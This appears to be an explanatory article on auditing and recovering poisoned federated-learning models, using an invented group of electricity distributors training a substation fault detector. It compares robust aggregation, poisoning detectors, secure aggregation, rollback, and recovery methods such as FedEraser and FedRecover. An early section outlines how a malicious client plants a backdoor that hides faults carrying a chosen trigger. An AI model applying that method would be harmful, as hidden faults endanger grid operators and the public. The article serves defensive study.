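# Auditing and Rolling Back Federated Learning Models in Critical Infrastructure

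## Federated learning in infrastructure and how it is poisoned

Federated learning lets many organisations train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update, to a server called the coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates into a better model and sends it back to the clients. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses the method to predict credit risk. Power companies and other infrastructure operators have adopted it because they hold data that they are not allowed or not willing to share.

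The coordinator never sees the data behind an update, so a client under an attacker's control can send updates that corrupt, or poison, the shared model. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *FedRecover* that detection methods need many updates to identify malicious clients with confidence, and that the model has often been poisoned by then. Removing a malicious client prevents further harm but does not repair the model, so the operators still have to restore a sound version and account for what they did.

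### Why operators train this way

Power-sector data is scattered partly for legal reasons. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) points to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and to NERC CIP, the North American cybersecurity standards for the grid, which restrict the exchange of customers' consumption patterns and infrastructure data. A Delft thesis, *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks*, describes the same barrier between the companies that run high-voltage lines and those that run local networks. Both would benefit from estimating voltages jointly, but neither can freely share measurements, archives or network details.

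*Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports that owners of small generators also fear an intruder could use shared data to learn how their equipment works, and that some distrust the utility. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies lend some support to the fear of intruders in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which warns that a central store of operational data helps attackers plan more precise physical damage. *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) adds engineering obstacles, including narrow bandwidth, intermittent links and devices behind utility firewalls.

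The Purdue model divides a plant's networks into levels, from the sensors and actuators at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3. Local controllers at level 1 may run small pre-trained models, supervisory systems at level 2 use models to warn of equipment anomalies, and systems at level 3 use archived data to forecast maintenance. A substation fault detector would run at level 1 or 2, close enough to the physical process that a wrong answer could delay the response to a damaged line.

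It is less clear how much of this is used outside the laboratory. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, says that few researchers had investigated whether the method is feasible on the grid.

### One round of training

In the invented example used throughout, twenty electricity distributors train a model that reads current and voltage recordings from substations and reports faults. The model has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, or 40 MB in total, and training lasts 200 rounds. In the closest published counterpart, Ghosh and Mittal (2025) applied federated learning to the maintenance of substation equipment across several utilities and found that the best training method depended on how the utilities' data differed.

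A round starts when the coordinator sends the current model to all 20 distributors. Each distributor trains the model further on its own recordings, then subtracts the model it received from the result. The difference, also 40 MB, is its update. The coordinator collects the 20 updates, 800 MB in all, combines them using a formula called the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the model. It may then save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

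The most common aggregation rule is a weighted average, known as federated averaging or FedAvg:

w(t+1) = w(t) + p₁Δ₁(t) + p₂Δ₂(t) + … + p₂₀Δ₂₀(t), where pᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₀)

Here w(t) is the list of parameters at the start of round t, Δᵢ(t) is the update from distributor i, and nᵢ is the number of recordings that distributor trained on. A distributor with 8,000 of the group's 100,000 recordings has a weight of 0.08, so if its update raises a parameter by 0.5, it adds 0.04 to the shared parameter.

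Nothing in the formula limits the size of an update. If the same distributor sends 12.5 times the change it wants, the weight cancels and it gets the whole change. This is why, as Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, observes, a single corrupted institution can move a weighted average as far as it likes. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may behave arbitrarily.)

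### Two ways to poison the fault detector

Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse at everything. In the example, the detector would miss faults and raise false alarms at all 20 companies. The damage is disruptive, but testing the detector on ordinary recordings reveals it.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model errs only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the example, it fails to report faults that have a particular pattern. Cao and colleagues describe the usual method, which applies directly here. An attacker who controls one distributor's training server copies its fault recordings, adds the pattern to each copy (a faint ripple at a fixed frequency, say), and relabels the copies "no fault". The server then trains on the originals and copies together, so its update teaches the shared model to recognise faults in general but ignore those with the ripple. Before sending the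 update, the attacker may scale it up so that it outweighs the honest ones. Later, anyone who can produce the ripple at a substation can hide a fault there.

Such an attack is measured by its attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The model's ordinary accuracy shows almost no sign of the attack. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The model classified 83.7% of test images correctly without an attack and 84.3% with one of the backdoors, which succeeded on 95.6% of the chosen inputs.

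### Why defences during training leave a gap

One defence replaces the weighted average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. The median rule takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours. Each rule tolerates a limited number of attackers. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to withstand f malicious ones, so a group of 20 distributors could tolerate up to eight malicious members. Bulyan, a stricter relative of Krum, needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so the same group could tolerate only four.

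Tests by Jia and colleagues show that practice can depart far from the theory, in which one bad distributor among 20 is no threat. They used three attacks. "Scaling" here puts a trigger in the training data but does not multiply the update. "A little is enough" (ALIE) crafts updates to hide among the honest ones. "Edge" mislabels rare, unusual inputs and needs no trigger. The defences were the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, which gives the coordinator a small clean data set of its own, and FLAME, which filters suspicious updates. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, a much easier task than CIFAR-10. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

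| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10: scaling | CIFAR-10: ALIE | CIFAR-10: edge | MNIST: scaling | MNIST: ALIE | MNIST: edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (FedAvg) | 68.2 | 95.6 | 17.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 99.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.0 | 75.4 | 33.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 98.0 |
| Median | 93.0 | 98.0 | 35.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 96.0 |
| FLTrust | 64.2 | 96.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 58.0 |
| FLAME | 64.4 | 95.8 | 8.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

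The robust rules nearly eliminated two of the three attacks on handwritten digits but mostly failed on colour photographs. Against the scaling attack on the photographs, the median and the trimmed mean did worse than the plain average. Both datasets contain images, not grid recordings, and a fifth of the clients were malicious, so the numbers do not transfer to the distributors. But an operator has no obvious way to know in advance which dataset its own data will resemble.

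Much of the trouble comes from differences between clients' data. The rules are designed to detect unusual updates, but an honest client with unusual data produces those too. For example, a distributor with long rural overhead lines records different faults from one with buried city cables. Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on real medical data sets with four to six hospitals and found that robust rules without data weights consistently discounted the hospital with the most atypical updates. This was the smallest hospital in one data set, while larger hospitals lost influence in the other two.

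Weighting by data size creates a different danger, since one large participant can dominate the result. In Malkani's skin-image data, one centre held 53.4% of the training images, so it alone determined the result under the weighted median. When that centre turned malicious, the rules that depend on the weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points to the attack, beyond what they lost by no longer having its honest data. The count-based rules lost only 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack. Robust rules can therefore contain this kind of attack in a small consortium, though Malkani tested disruption of the whole model and not backdoors.

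Researchers have tried to make the aggregation rules work when clients' data differ, often by mixing updates before aggregation. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that mixing can lower the number of attackers a rule tolerates. For example, if the coordinator averages the updates of the 20 distributors in pairs, the rule receives ten inputs, and one attacker can spoil a whole pair. The median then tolerates at most four attackers, compared with nine without mixing. Newer rules may do better. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores clients on both the closeness and the dissimilarity of their updates, and reports a usable model in settings where clients' data differ and established rules fail.

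The other line of defence tries to identify malicious clients and expel them. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Jia and colleagues found that under the scaling attack it classified 96% of clients correctly on MNIST, but only 40% on CIFAR-10, where it missed 85% of the malicious ones. Under ALIE, it misclassified every client on both datasets because it separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels. The researchers propose a rival tool, so they have an interest in such results, but one of their objections holds regardless. A client that poisons only its data and then follows the protocol faithfully sends consistent updates, so FLDetector has no inconsistency to detect.

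False accusations also do harm, because expelling an honest distributor removes its recordings. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks occur together. Even a detector with a high catch rate can miss many malicious updates over a long training run. FedMAST, a detector presented in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), caught 92% of the malicious updates in one attack, but it rejected every malicious update and no honest ones in only 9% of the attacked rounds. At that catch rate, a distributor that attacked in all 200 rounds would get about 15 poisoned updates into the model.

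Then there is the wait. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, give a lower bound on the number of observations K that a detector needs of each client when it judges clients by their history:

K ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / ‖b‖²

Here b is the bias the attacker adds to each update, and σ measures the ordinary noise in updates. The z terms are standard statistical constants that depend on the error rates the operator accepts. With a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching a real attacker, the squared bracket is about 7.85. Exposing an attacker whose bias equals the noise then takes eight observations. If the bias is half the noise, it takes 32, and if the bias is a fifth of the noise, it takes 197, nearly all of a 200-round training run. If a distributor takes part in only half the rounds, detection takes twice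 as many rounds.

Behfar and Mortier propose to shorten the time it takes to detect poisoning by training several models in parallel on different subsets of clients and checking where the models disagree. In simulations with 100 clients, this method flagged backdoors almost immediately. Slow-drift attacks, which spread a small bias over many rounds, were the hardest to detect, with detection scores between 0.3 and 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

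Suppose one distributor starts to poison the fault detector in round 60 with a bias half as large as the noise. The coordinator has grounds to expel that distributor after round 91 at the earliest. For most of those 32 rounds, the other 19 distributors have trained from a model that already contained some of the poison, and their honest updates have adapted to it. Subtracting the attacker's contributions therefore does not yield the model that the 19 would have built alone. Jia and colleagues start from a worse case, in which every defence during training has failed and the first sign of trouble is a wrong answer from a model already in service.

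### Secure aggregation

All the defences that compare updates require the coordinator to see each update individually. Many operators would rather keep their updates hidden from the coordinator, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues list as a threat an "honest-but-curious" server that runs the protocol correctly but tries to infer private information from what it receives.

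Secure aggregation is the usual way to let the coordinator learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains the standard protocol, SecAgg, using an example with three clients. Before sending their updates, each pair of clients agrees on a random seed, from which both generate the same random mask. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that each client then adds to its update the masks it shares with lower-numbered clients and subtracts those it shares with higher-numbered ones.

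In a one-parameter example, distributors 1, 2 and 3 propose changes of 5, −2 and 4. The mask is 30 between distributors 1 and 2, −12 between 1 and 3, and 17 between 2 and 3.

| Distributor | True change | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 − 30 + 12 | −13 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 + 30 − 17 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 12 + 17 | 9 |
| Sum | 7 | | 7 |

Each mask enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them vanish and the coordinator obtains the correct total. The individual values tell it nothing useful. (Real protocols calculate with whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random.)

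The masks no longer cancel if a client loses its connection. If distributor 3 drops out after agreeing on its masks, the other two values add up to −2, although the true sum of their changes is 3. The clients therefore give each other shares of their secrets in advance, so that those still connected can help the coordinator reconstruct the missing masks. But if distributor 3 was only slow, its update arrives after the coordinator has learned these masks, which would let the coordinator uncover the update. To prevent this, every client also adds its own private mask.

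The protection also hinders the defender. A coordinator that receives only the total of 7 cannot take a median of the clients' updates, run a detector on each one, or store them for a later investigation.

### Rolling back the service and rolling back the training

"Rollback" can refer to two procedures here, which solve different problems. Deployment rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. For example, the distributors could replace the suspect fault detector with last quarter's version, without new training. If they can't trust any earlier version, they can switch the model off, and CISA advises owners to keep a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Both steps protect the substations temporarily but don't produce a better model.

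Training rollback aims to produce a better model. The coordinator goes back to an earlier checkpoint, excludes the clients found to be malicious, and resumes training with the rest. In the example, it would load the checkpoint from round 59 and rerun rounds 60 to 200 with 19 distributors, 59 fewer rounds than starting over would take.

That saving depends on knowing that the attack began in round 60. Cao and colleagues point out that the coordinator generally does not know when an attack started, so it may be unable to simply return to a clean model. If it guesses round 80, it restores a checkpoint that already includes 20 rounds of poisoned updates. Last quarter's version in the substations may also be poisoned.

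The coordinator can avoid the guess by retraining from scratch, which means discarding the model, initialising a new one and training it with the remaining clients. Researchers use the result as the standard for judging faster recovery methods. The 19 distributors have to repeat all 200 rounds, which Cao and colleagues consider potentially intolerable for clients with little computing power. Retraining also depends on the coordinator having expelled the right clients, because a malicious distributor that the detector missed can poison the new model too.

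## The case for rebuilding the model from stored updates

When the coordinator expels a distributor, the operators usually have good evidence of who attacked but poor evidence of when. They need the date only if they want to keep part of the old training run. If they restart from the initial model, which no client had yet influenced, they need only the list of attackers. The usual objection is that honest clients would have to do all their training twice, but supporters of this approach reply that if the coordinator kept those clients' updates, it can reuse them and ask the clients to repeat only a small part of the work.

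### What retraining guarantees and what it costs

Retraining from scratch leaves no trace of an expelled client in the model, because the client's data and updates never enter the calculation. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves this in about one line.

The main drawback, according to the same work, is the need to keep the full data set. In federated learning, the clients must keep it. All 19 remaining distributors must still have the recordings they used, reconnect, and stay connected for 200 rounds. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, warn that clients may not be available after training, particularly where they take part voluntarily or connect only occasionally.

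Retraining the fault detector with 19 clients for 200 rounds takes 3,800 client-rounds, where a client-round is one client's work in one round. Each distributor downloads 40 MB and uploads 40 MB per round, for a total of 16 GB over the whole run. A company with its own data centre can handle that. Cao and colleagues were worried about the load on smartphones and small connected devices, so the case for avoiding retraining is stronger if the clients are small computers in substations than if they are servers at head office.

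### Why replaying the old updates fails

Replaying the history is the least demanding way to use it. The coordinator returns to the initial model and adds the stored updates round by round, leaving out those from the expelled client. This requires no work from the remaining clients.

Replaying only the honest updates can distort the model, because those updates were reactions to a poisoned model. Suppose an attacker pushes one parameter up by 0.2 in every round, and the honest distributors, whose data show that it is too high, push it down by 0.2, so it stays where it is. If the coordinator deletes the attacker's updates and replays the rest, the parameter falls by 0.2 in every round, and after 50 rounds it is 10 below where it started.

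Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, found that rebuilding a model from stored updates alone can fail badly. They trained a classifier on MNIST for 2,000 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and then rebuilt it without the attackers. Models retrained from scratch misclassified 5 to 7% of the test digits. Models rebuilt from stored updates alone misclassified 85 to 90%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits. The backdoor's attack success rate also fell to zero in these models, but that means little because they classified digits little better than chance.

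Replay reduced accuracy less in a shorter run. In *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning*, Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger (2025) removed one of 25 clients after 30 rounds. The replayed model was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the retrained one on MNIST, and more than 20 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. A little extra training then recovered most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with only five participating clients and a heavily compressed history, accuracy was 49% after one extra round, 63% after five and 67% after ten, compared with 69% for retraining.

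The old updates are therefore worth keeping as a rough guide, as long as fresh ones correct them. The remaining questions are how many fresh updates the coordinator needs and how it should combine them with the old ones.

### FedEraser: the old size and a new direction

*Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first method of this kind, FedEraser. During training, the coordinator saves every client's update at regular intervals, for example in every second round. To remove a client, it returns to the initial model and works through the saved rounds in order. It can apply the first saved set of updates unchanged, because the clients computed them from a model that the removed client had not yet influenced.

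In each later saved round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model and send the result. The coordinator then calibrates each client's stored update:

calibrated update = ‖stored update‖ × fresh update / ‖fresh update‖

The double bars denote the length of an update, treated as a vector in parameter space. The formula combines the length of the stored update, which shows how far the model had to move at that stage of training, with the direction of the fresh update. The fresh update comes from a training session too short to show the full distance, but that session starts from a model built without the expelled client.

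In a model with two parameters, for example, the stored update might be (3, 4), which has length 5, and the fresh update (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The calibrated update is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). The coordinator averages the calibrated updates with the usual data weights, adds the average to the model and moves on to the next saved round.

Liu and colleagues saved updates from every second round and halved the local training, which cut the work to about a quarter. In tests with 20 clients, FedEraser was about four times as fast as retraining, and its accuracy on test data differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.61% over four data sets. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated model classified 56.2% of test images correctly, compared with 40.8% when the same stored updates were replayed without calibration. On a set of US census records, the average angle between the final layers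 of the calibrated and retrained models was 4.0 degrees, compared with 10.6 degrees without calibration.

The clients removed in these tests were ordinary ones, not attackers, so the results may not hold for poisoned models. If an attack caused honest clients to send large corrections, their stored updates are too large for rebuilding the model without the attacker, and calibration preserves their magnitude.

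Saving fewer rounds may also leave more of a removed client's influence in the model. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the interval from one round to ten on the census data, accuracy on the removed client's own records rose from 83.8% to 84.4%, while accuracy on the test data fell slightly. They suggest that part of the client's influence had survived. The results on their other two data sets are less clear, because accuracy rose on both the removed client's data and the test data, which would also happen if the longer interval had simply produced a better model.

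For the fault detector, FedEraser with these settings would need the 19 distributors to reconnect for about 100 of the 200 rounds and do half the usual training in each.

### FedRecover: estimating what a client would send

Cao and colleagues ask less of the clients. In their method, FedRecover, the coordinator estimates most of the fresh updates instead of requesting them. They treat an update as a gradient, which is the slope of the client's error at the current parameters. The coordinator subtracts a small multiple of it from the model to reduce the error. The estimate for one client in one round is:

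estimated update = stored update + H × (new model − old model)

The old model is the one the client received in that round of the original training. The new model is the rebuilt one at the same round. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the client's error, or how fast its slope changes as the parameters change.

Suppose the model has a single parameter w and the client's error is (w − 0.6)². In the original training, w was 1.0 and the client sent the slope at that point, 0.8. In the rebuilt model, w is 0.9. The curvature is 2, so the estimated slope is 0.8 + 2 × (0.9 − 1.0) = 0.6. This is exactly what the client would have sent, obtained without the client having to compute it.

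The curvature of a real error surface varies from point to point. The formula is still exact if H is the average curvature along the straight line between the old model and the new one, but nobody can compute that average for a large model. With 10 million parameters, H is a 10-million-by-10-million matrix, which would require 400 TB of storage for each client.

FedRecover avoids the table by using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to approximate the product of H and the model difference directly. For a few earlier rounds in which the client did send a fresh update, the algorithm compares the difference between the new and old models with the difference between the fresh and stored updates. Suppose that in one such round the old parameter was 1.2 and the stored update 1.2, while the new parameter was 1.1 and the fresh update 1.0. The updates differ by 0.2 and the parameters by 0.1,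 so the curvature is 2. Cao and colleagues kept only two such comparisons per client at any time.

The comparisons require real updates, so the clients still have to compute them in some rounds. FedRecover starts with a warm-up, 20 rounds by default, in which all remaining clients train as usual. The coordinator then estimates the updates, except in every tenth round, when all the clients send real ones again and the coordinator renews its comparisons. These periodic corrections keep the curvature estimates from going out of date as the model changes.

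Two further steps limit the damage from bad estimates. In abnormality fixing, the coordinator asks a client for its real update if any value in the estimate exceeds a threshold. The coordinator sets this threshold from the stored history so that, in any round, at most one in a million values in the remaining clients' original updates would have exceeded it. In final tuning, the clients send real updates for the last five rounds, because ending on estimates can make the model unstable.

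The distributors could shorten the warm-up from the default 20 rounds to 10. They would also take part in the 5 final rounds and in every tenth of the 185 rounds in between, which adds 18 rounds of corrections. That makes 10 + 18 + 5 = 33 of the 200 rounds, or 627 client-rounds instead of 3,800, a reduction of 83.5%. With the default warm-up, they would take part in 42 rounds, a reduction of 79%. The coordinator would estimate the remaining updates itself, more than 3,000 of them.

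Abnormality fixing would add to the clients' work, and how much is hard to predict. In an update with 10 million values, a tolerance of one in a million allows ten values above the threshold, but a single one is enough to trigger a request. Operators would probably have to adjust the tolerance to the size of their model.

### How well FedRecover worked

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on two image collections, a set of retail purchase records, and motion-sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, each of whom counted as one client. The other data sets each had 100 clients. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round, either with a backdoor or with the Trim attack, which crafts updates to make the shared model less accurate. The coordinator used a weighted average, a median or a trimmed mean to combine the clients' updates.

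In one of the harder tests, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in an MNIST classifier that used the trimmed mean, and the attack succeeded on every chosen input. Retraining and FedRecover both cut the attack success rate to 1%, with an error of 7% on ordinary digits. FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of the work of retraining. Most of that saving comes from the schedule, which with the default settings requires real updates in 222 of 2,000 rounds, or 11%. A short run like the distributors' saves less because the warm-up and final tuning take up a larger share of the rounds.

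Cao and colleagues also removed the correction steps one at a time, after a Trim attack. The figures are percentages.

| Version | MNIST: error | MNIST: client work saved | Purchases: error | Purchases: client work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No periodic correction | 37 | 93 | 35 | 97 |
| No abnormality fixing | 26 | 89 | 14 | 88 |
| No final tuning | 9 | 88 | 18 | 86 |
| Complete FedRecover | 7 | 88 | 13 | 86 |

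Periodic correction did the most to keep the error down, and it accounts for most of the work that clients still have to do. Abnormality fixing was vital on the digits and final tuning was vital on the purchase records, but each hardly mattered on the other dataset. An operator would need to test on its own data before it could safely drop any of these steps.

The estimates are equally necessary. In another test on MNIST, the clients sent real updates on the usual schedule, but the coordinator made no estimates between them. The error was 52 to 68%, compared with 5 to 10% for the complete method, although the clients did about the same amount of work.

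A simpler way to reduce the number of retraining rounds is to have each client process more data before it reports. When Cao and colleagues tried this with 50 batches of data per round instead of one, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation by the clients. Distributors with fast servers and slow connections might reasonably prefer this method.

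Differences between the clients' data reduce the saving. The more the data differed in the tests, the more estimates looked abnormal after a Trim attack, and the more often the coordinator had to ask for real updates. When the differences were very large, the error rose for both FedRecover and retraining because the aggregation rules no longer worked well. The distributors should expect to save less than the schedule suggests, because their networks mix rural overhead lines and city cables.

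### Mistakes in the list of culprits

FedRecover relies on a list of malicious clients, so mistakes in that list matter. Cao and colleagues tested it with detectors that missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly flagged up to half of the honest ones. After a Trim attack, FedRecover's models had almost the same error as models retrained using the same faulty list. With weighted-average aggregation, however, FedRecover did worse than retraining once the detector missed at least 40% of the malicious clients.

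Cao and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the small number of rounds in which a missed attacker can send new updates. That is probably only part of the reason, because the attacker's old updates also affect the estimates in all the other rounds. The aggregation rule must be preventing much of the harm. If the detector misses 10 of 20 attackers, they make up 10 of the 90 remaining clients, and the trimmed mean in these tests discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter. A weighted average discards nothing, which is consistent with the exception. The comparison shows only that FedRecover is about as tolerant as retraining. Wang and colleagues have since designed an attack on the recovery process itself.

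### What the mathematical bound covers

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the rebuilt model ŵ(t) and the retrained model w(t) after t rounds:

‖ŵ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ qᵗ ‖ŵ(0) − w(0)‖ + ηM (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

Here η is the learning rate, the multiple of the combined update that the coordinator subtracts in each round. M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ is the smallest curvature of the clients' error. Because q is less than 1, any difference between the starting models fades as t grows. The remaining distance is at most ηM / (1 − q). For example, if η is 0.1 and μ is 1.9, then q is 0.9 and that distance is at most M. If the estimates are perfect, M is zero and the rebuilt model converges to the retrained one.

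The proof assumes that each client's error is strongly convex, meaning its surface is a single bowl curving upward everywhere by at least μ. A neural network's error surface generally has many valleys, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for such models. They also assume that the server combines updates by weighted average, that abnormality fixing is not used, and that every malicious client is detected. If the fault detector is a neural network, its operators have to rely on test results, whereas retraining would give them a proof.

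The bound also takes M as given, although a severe attack can make it larger. If the true curvature in the one-parameter example is 2 but L-BFGS estimates 2.5, the error in the update is 0.5 times the distance between the old and new models, which is 0.05 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.5 at a distance of 1. An attack that dragged the old model far from where honest training would have taken it therefore makes the stored history harder to reuse. The tests with 40% malicious clients suggest that the warm-up and periodic corrections can counteract this on simple data.

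### The price of keeping everything

The clients' saving requires the coordinator to provide storage in every training run, whether or not anyone attacks. Lang and colleagues give the storage needed as the number of clients × rounds × parameters × bits per parameter. For the fault detector, the updates need 20 × 200 × 40 MB = 160 GB. FedRecover also needs the old model from each round, which adds 200 × 40 MB = 8 GB. FedEraser, storing updates from every second round, would need 80 GB.

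An ordinary hard disk holds that easily. Cao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each needed up to 200 GB in their experiments and considered it manageable. Even if the distributors trained a new version every quarter and kept all the updates, they would add only 640 GB a year. Storage becomes a serious problem with far more clients or much larger models. For a small image classifier, Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. A model of a billion parameters would need 16 TB for one run of the distributors' training. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as a barrier for systems that train for a long time or have limited resources. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing only selected rounds and restarting from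 a later checkpoint.

Compression can reduce the storage needed. Lang and colleagues save the updates of a random subset of clients in each round, skip groups of parameters whose updates have barely changed since the last save, and round off the rest. They cut storage by a factor of up to 32 and could still remove a client. At the maximum reduction, the distributors' 160 GB would shrink to 5 GB. However, they tested this with plain replay. FedRecover subtracts stored updates from fresh ones to measure curvature, so rounding errors could do more harm there.

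Nguyen and Pham's coordinator stores much less: a running summary for each client, with the average direction of its updates to the model's final layer and two other numbers. To remove a client, it retrains with only the remaining clients whose past updates agreed with the shared model and had little in common with the removed client's. In tests on images where one client had falsified its labels, this cut communication by about 69% and computation by 57 to 61% compared with full retraining. However, a group of 20 distributors may not want to leave out honest members, since the rebuilt detector could lose the ability to detect kinds of fault that only those members record.

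### When the stored history stops matching

The store is useful only if it is complete and correct. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists the need for accurate logs and the privacy questions raised by storage as weaknesses of recovery from stored updates. If a log paired an update with the wrong model, FedRecover would start its estimate from the wrong point. Recovery also needs access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. However, *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the estimate to updates that clients split into secret shares, in a setting without a coordinator.

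Another problem is that the store may lack updates that a rebuilt run would need, because many systems select clients at random in each round (*Update Selective Parameters*, 2024). A fixed group of 20 distributors that all take part in every round largely avoids this, but if a distributor was offline for a week, only new training can supply its missing updates.

According to the same work, stored updates become less useful with each removal because the recovery does not refresh them. Suppose the coordinator expels one distributor, rebuilds the fault detector and discovers a second culprit a month later. It can go back to the original history and leave out both, but that history comes from a training run with two attackers, so it differs more from the run the coordinator is trying to reproduce. If the group has trained the rebuilt model further since the first recovery, the coordinator also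 needs the updates from those later rounds. It therefore has to save the models and real updates from each recovery as carefully as those from the original training.

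## The case for returning to a recent saved model

Rebuilding from the initial model discards every round, including those before the attack began. If a distributor turned malicious in round 120, the first 119 rounds were sound, and repeating them is wasted work. Supporters of training rollback would keep the sound rounds. Some would even accept a slightly poisoned checkpoint, because they expect an attacker to have little influence on the model in the early rounds.

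### Checkpoint spacing and the date of the attack

Suppose the coordinator saves a checkpoint every 10 rounds, one of 20 distributors starts poisoning in round 120, and the coordinator expels it after round 170. The checkpoint from round 120 already contains a poisoned update, so the last clean one is from round 110. The remaining 19 distributors load the round 110 checkpoint and lose 60 rounds of training.

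Nine of those rounds, 111 to 119, were sound, and the group loses them only because the coordinator saved every tenth model. Saving all 200 would take 8 GB instead of 800 MB, so the distributors have little reason not to save them all. For a model with a billion parameters, each checkpoint would take 4 GB and all 200 would take 800 GB.

Misdating the start of the poisoning does more harm than spacing checkpoints widely. If the poisoning began at round 120 but investigators date it to round 140, they load the checkpoint from round 130, which includes 11 poisoned rounds. If they date it to round 100, they load the clean checkpoint from round 90 and repeat 20 more rounds than necessary. An operator who is unsure of the date should therefore choose an earlier one.

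### How long poison lasts

Limited evidence suggests that early poison fades. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a test on CIFAR-10 in which attackers poisoned only the first 120 rounds, and later rounds of clean training corrected the effect. Poison from later rounds was harder to correct and could remain effective for 30 to 50 rounds. If that held for the fault detector, expelling the attacker after round 170 and finishing the run might leave the poison in place, because only 30 rounds remain.

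Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attacks at different times in a ten-round training run on MNIST in which a quarter of the clients were malicious. False labels had little effect in the middle 30% of the rounds but did more harm in the last 30% or in every round. The researchers concluded that models can recover from earlier attacks, but did not test an attack confined to the first rounds.

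There is also evidence that early damage can be permanent. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained an image classifier with 64 clients that at first used only part of their data. If the clients had not switched to their full data by about round 20, the final accuracy was lower, however long they trained afterwards. This suggests that a poor start can permanently reduce a model's accuracy, even if an early backdoor disappears. The result doesn't show that a backdoor would survive, because the experiment tested missing data rather than poisoning.

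### How Crab chooses what to store

Jiang and colleagues developed Crab, the most complete method of this kind. The coordinator stores part of the training history, uses it to choose a checkpoint, and rebuilds the later rounds with FedEraser's calibration.

To choose which rounds to store, the coordinator divides the training run into windows, so that the stored rounds come from every stage of training. Each window lasts until the model's loss, a measure of its error on the training data, has fallen by 10%. If the loss falls by 90% over the whole run, there are 21 complete windows, most of them short and near the beginning, when the model improves quickly. Within each window, the coordinator measures how much the predictions changed from each model to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It keeps the 60%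 of rounds with the largest changes.

The formulas use the loss and the predictions on the full training data, which the coordinator in federated learning never receives. The distributors would have to do these calculations for the coordinator, or the coordinator would need its own representative data set.

In each stored round, the coordinator keeps only the 70% of client updates that point most nearly in the same direction as the combined update, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the combined update is (1, 0), a client update of (3, 4) scores 0.6 and one of (0, 5) scores zero. Jiang and colleagues regard a high score as a sign that the client contributed a lot.

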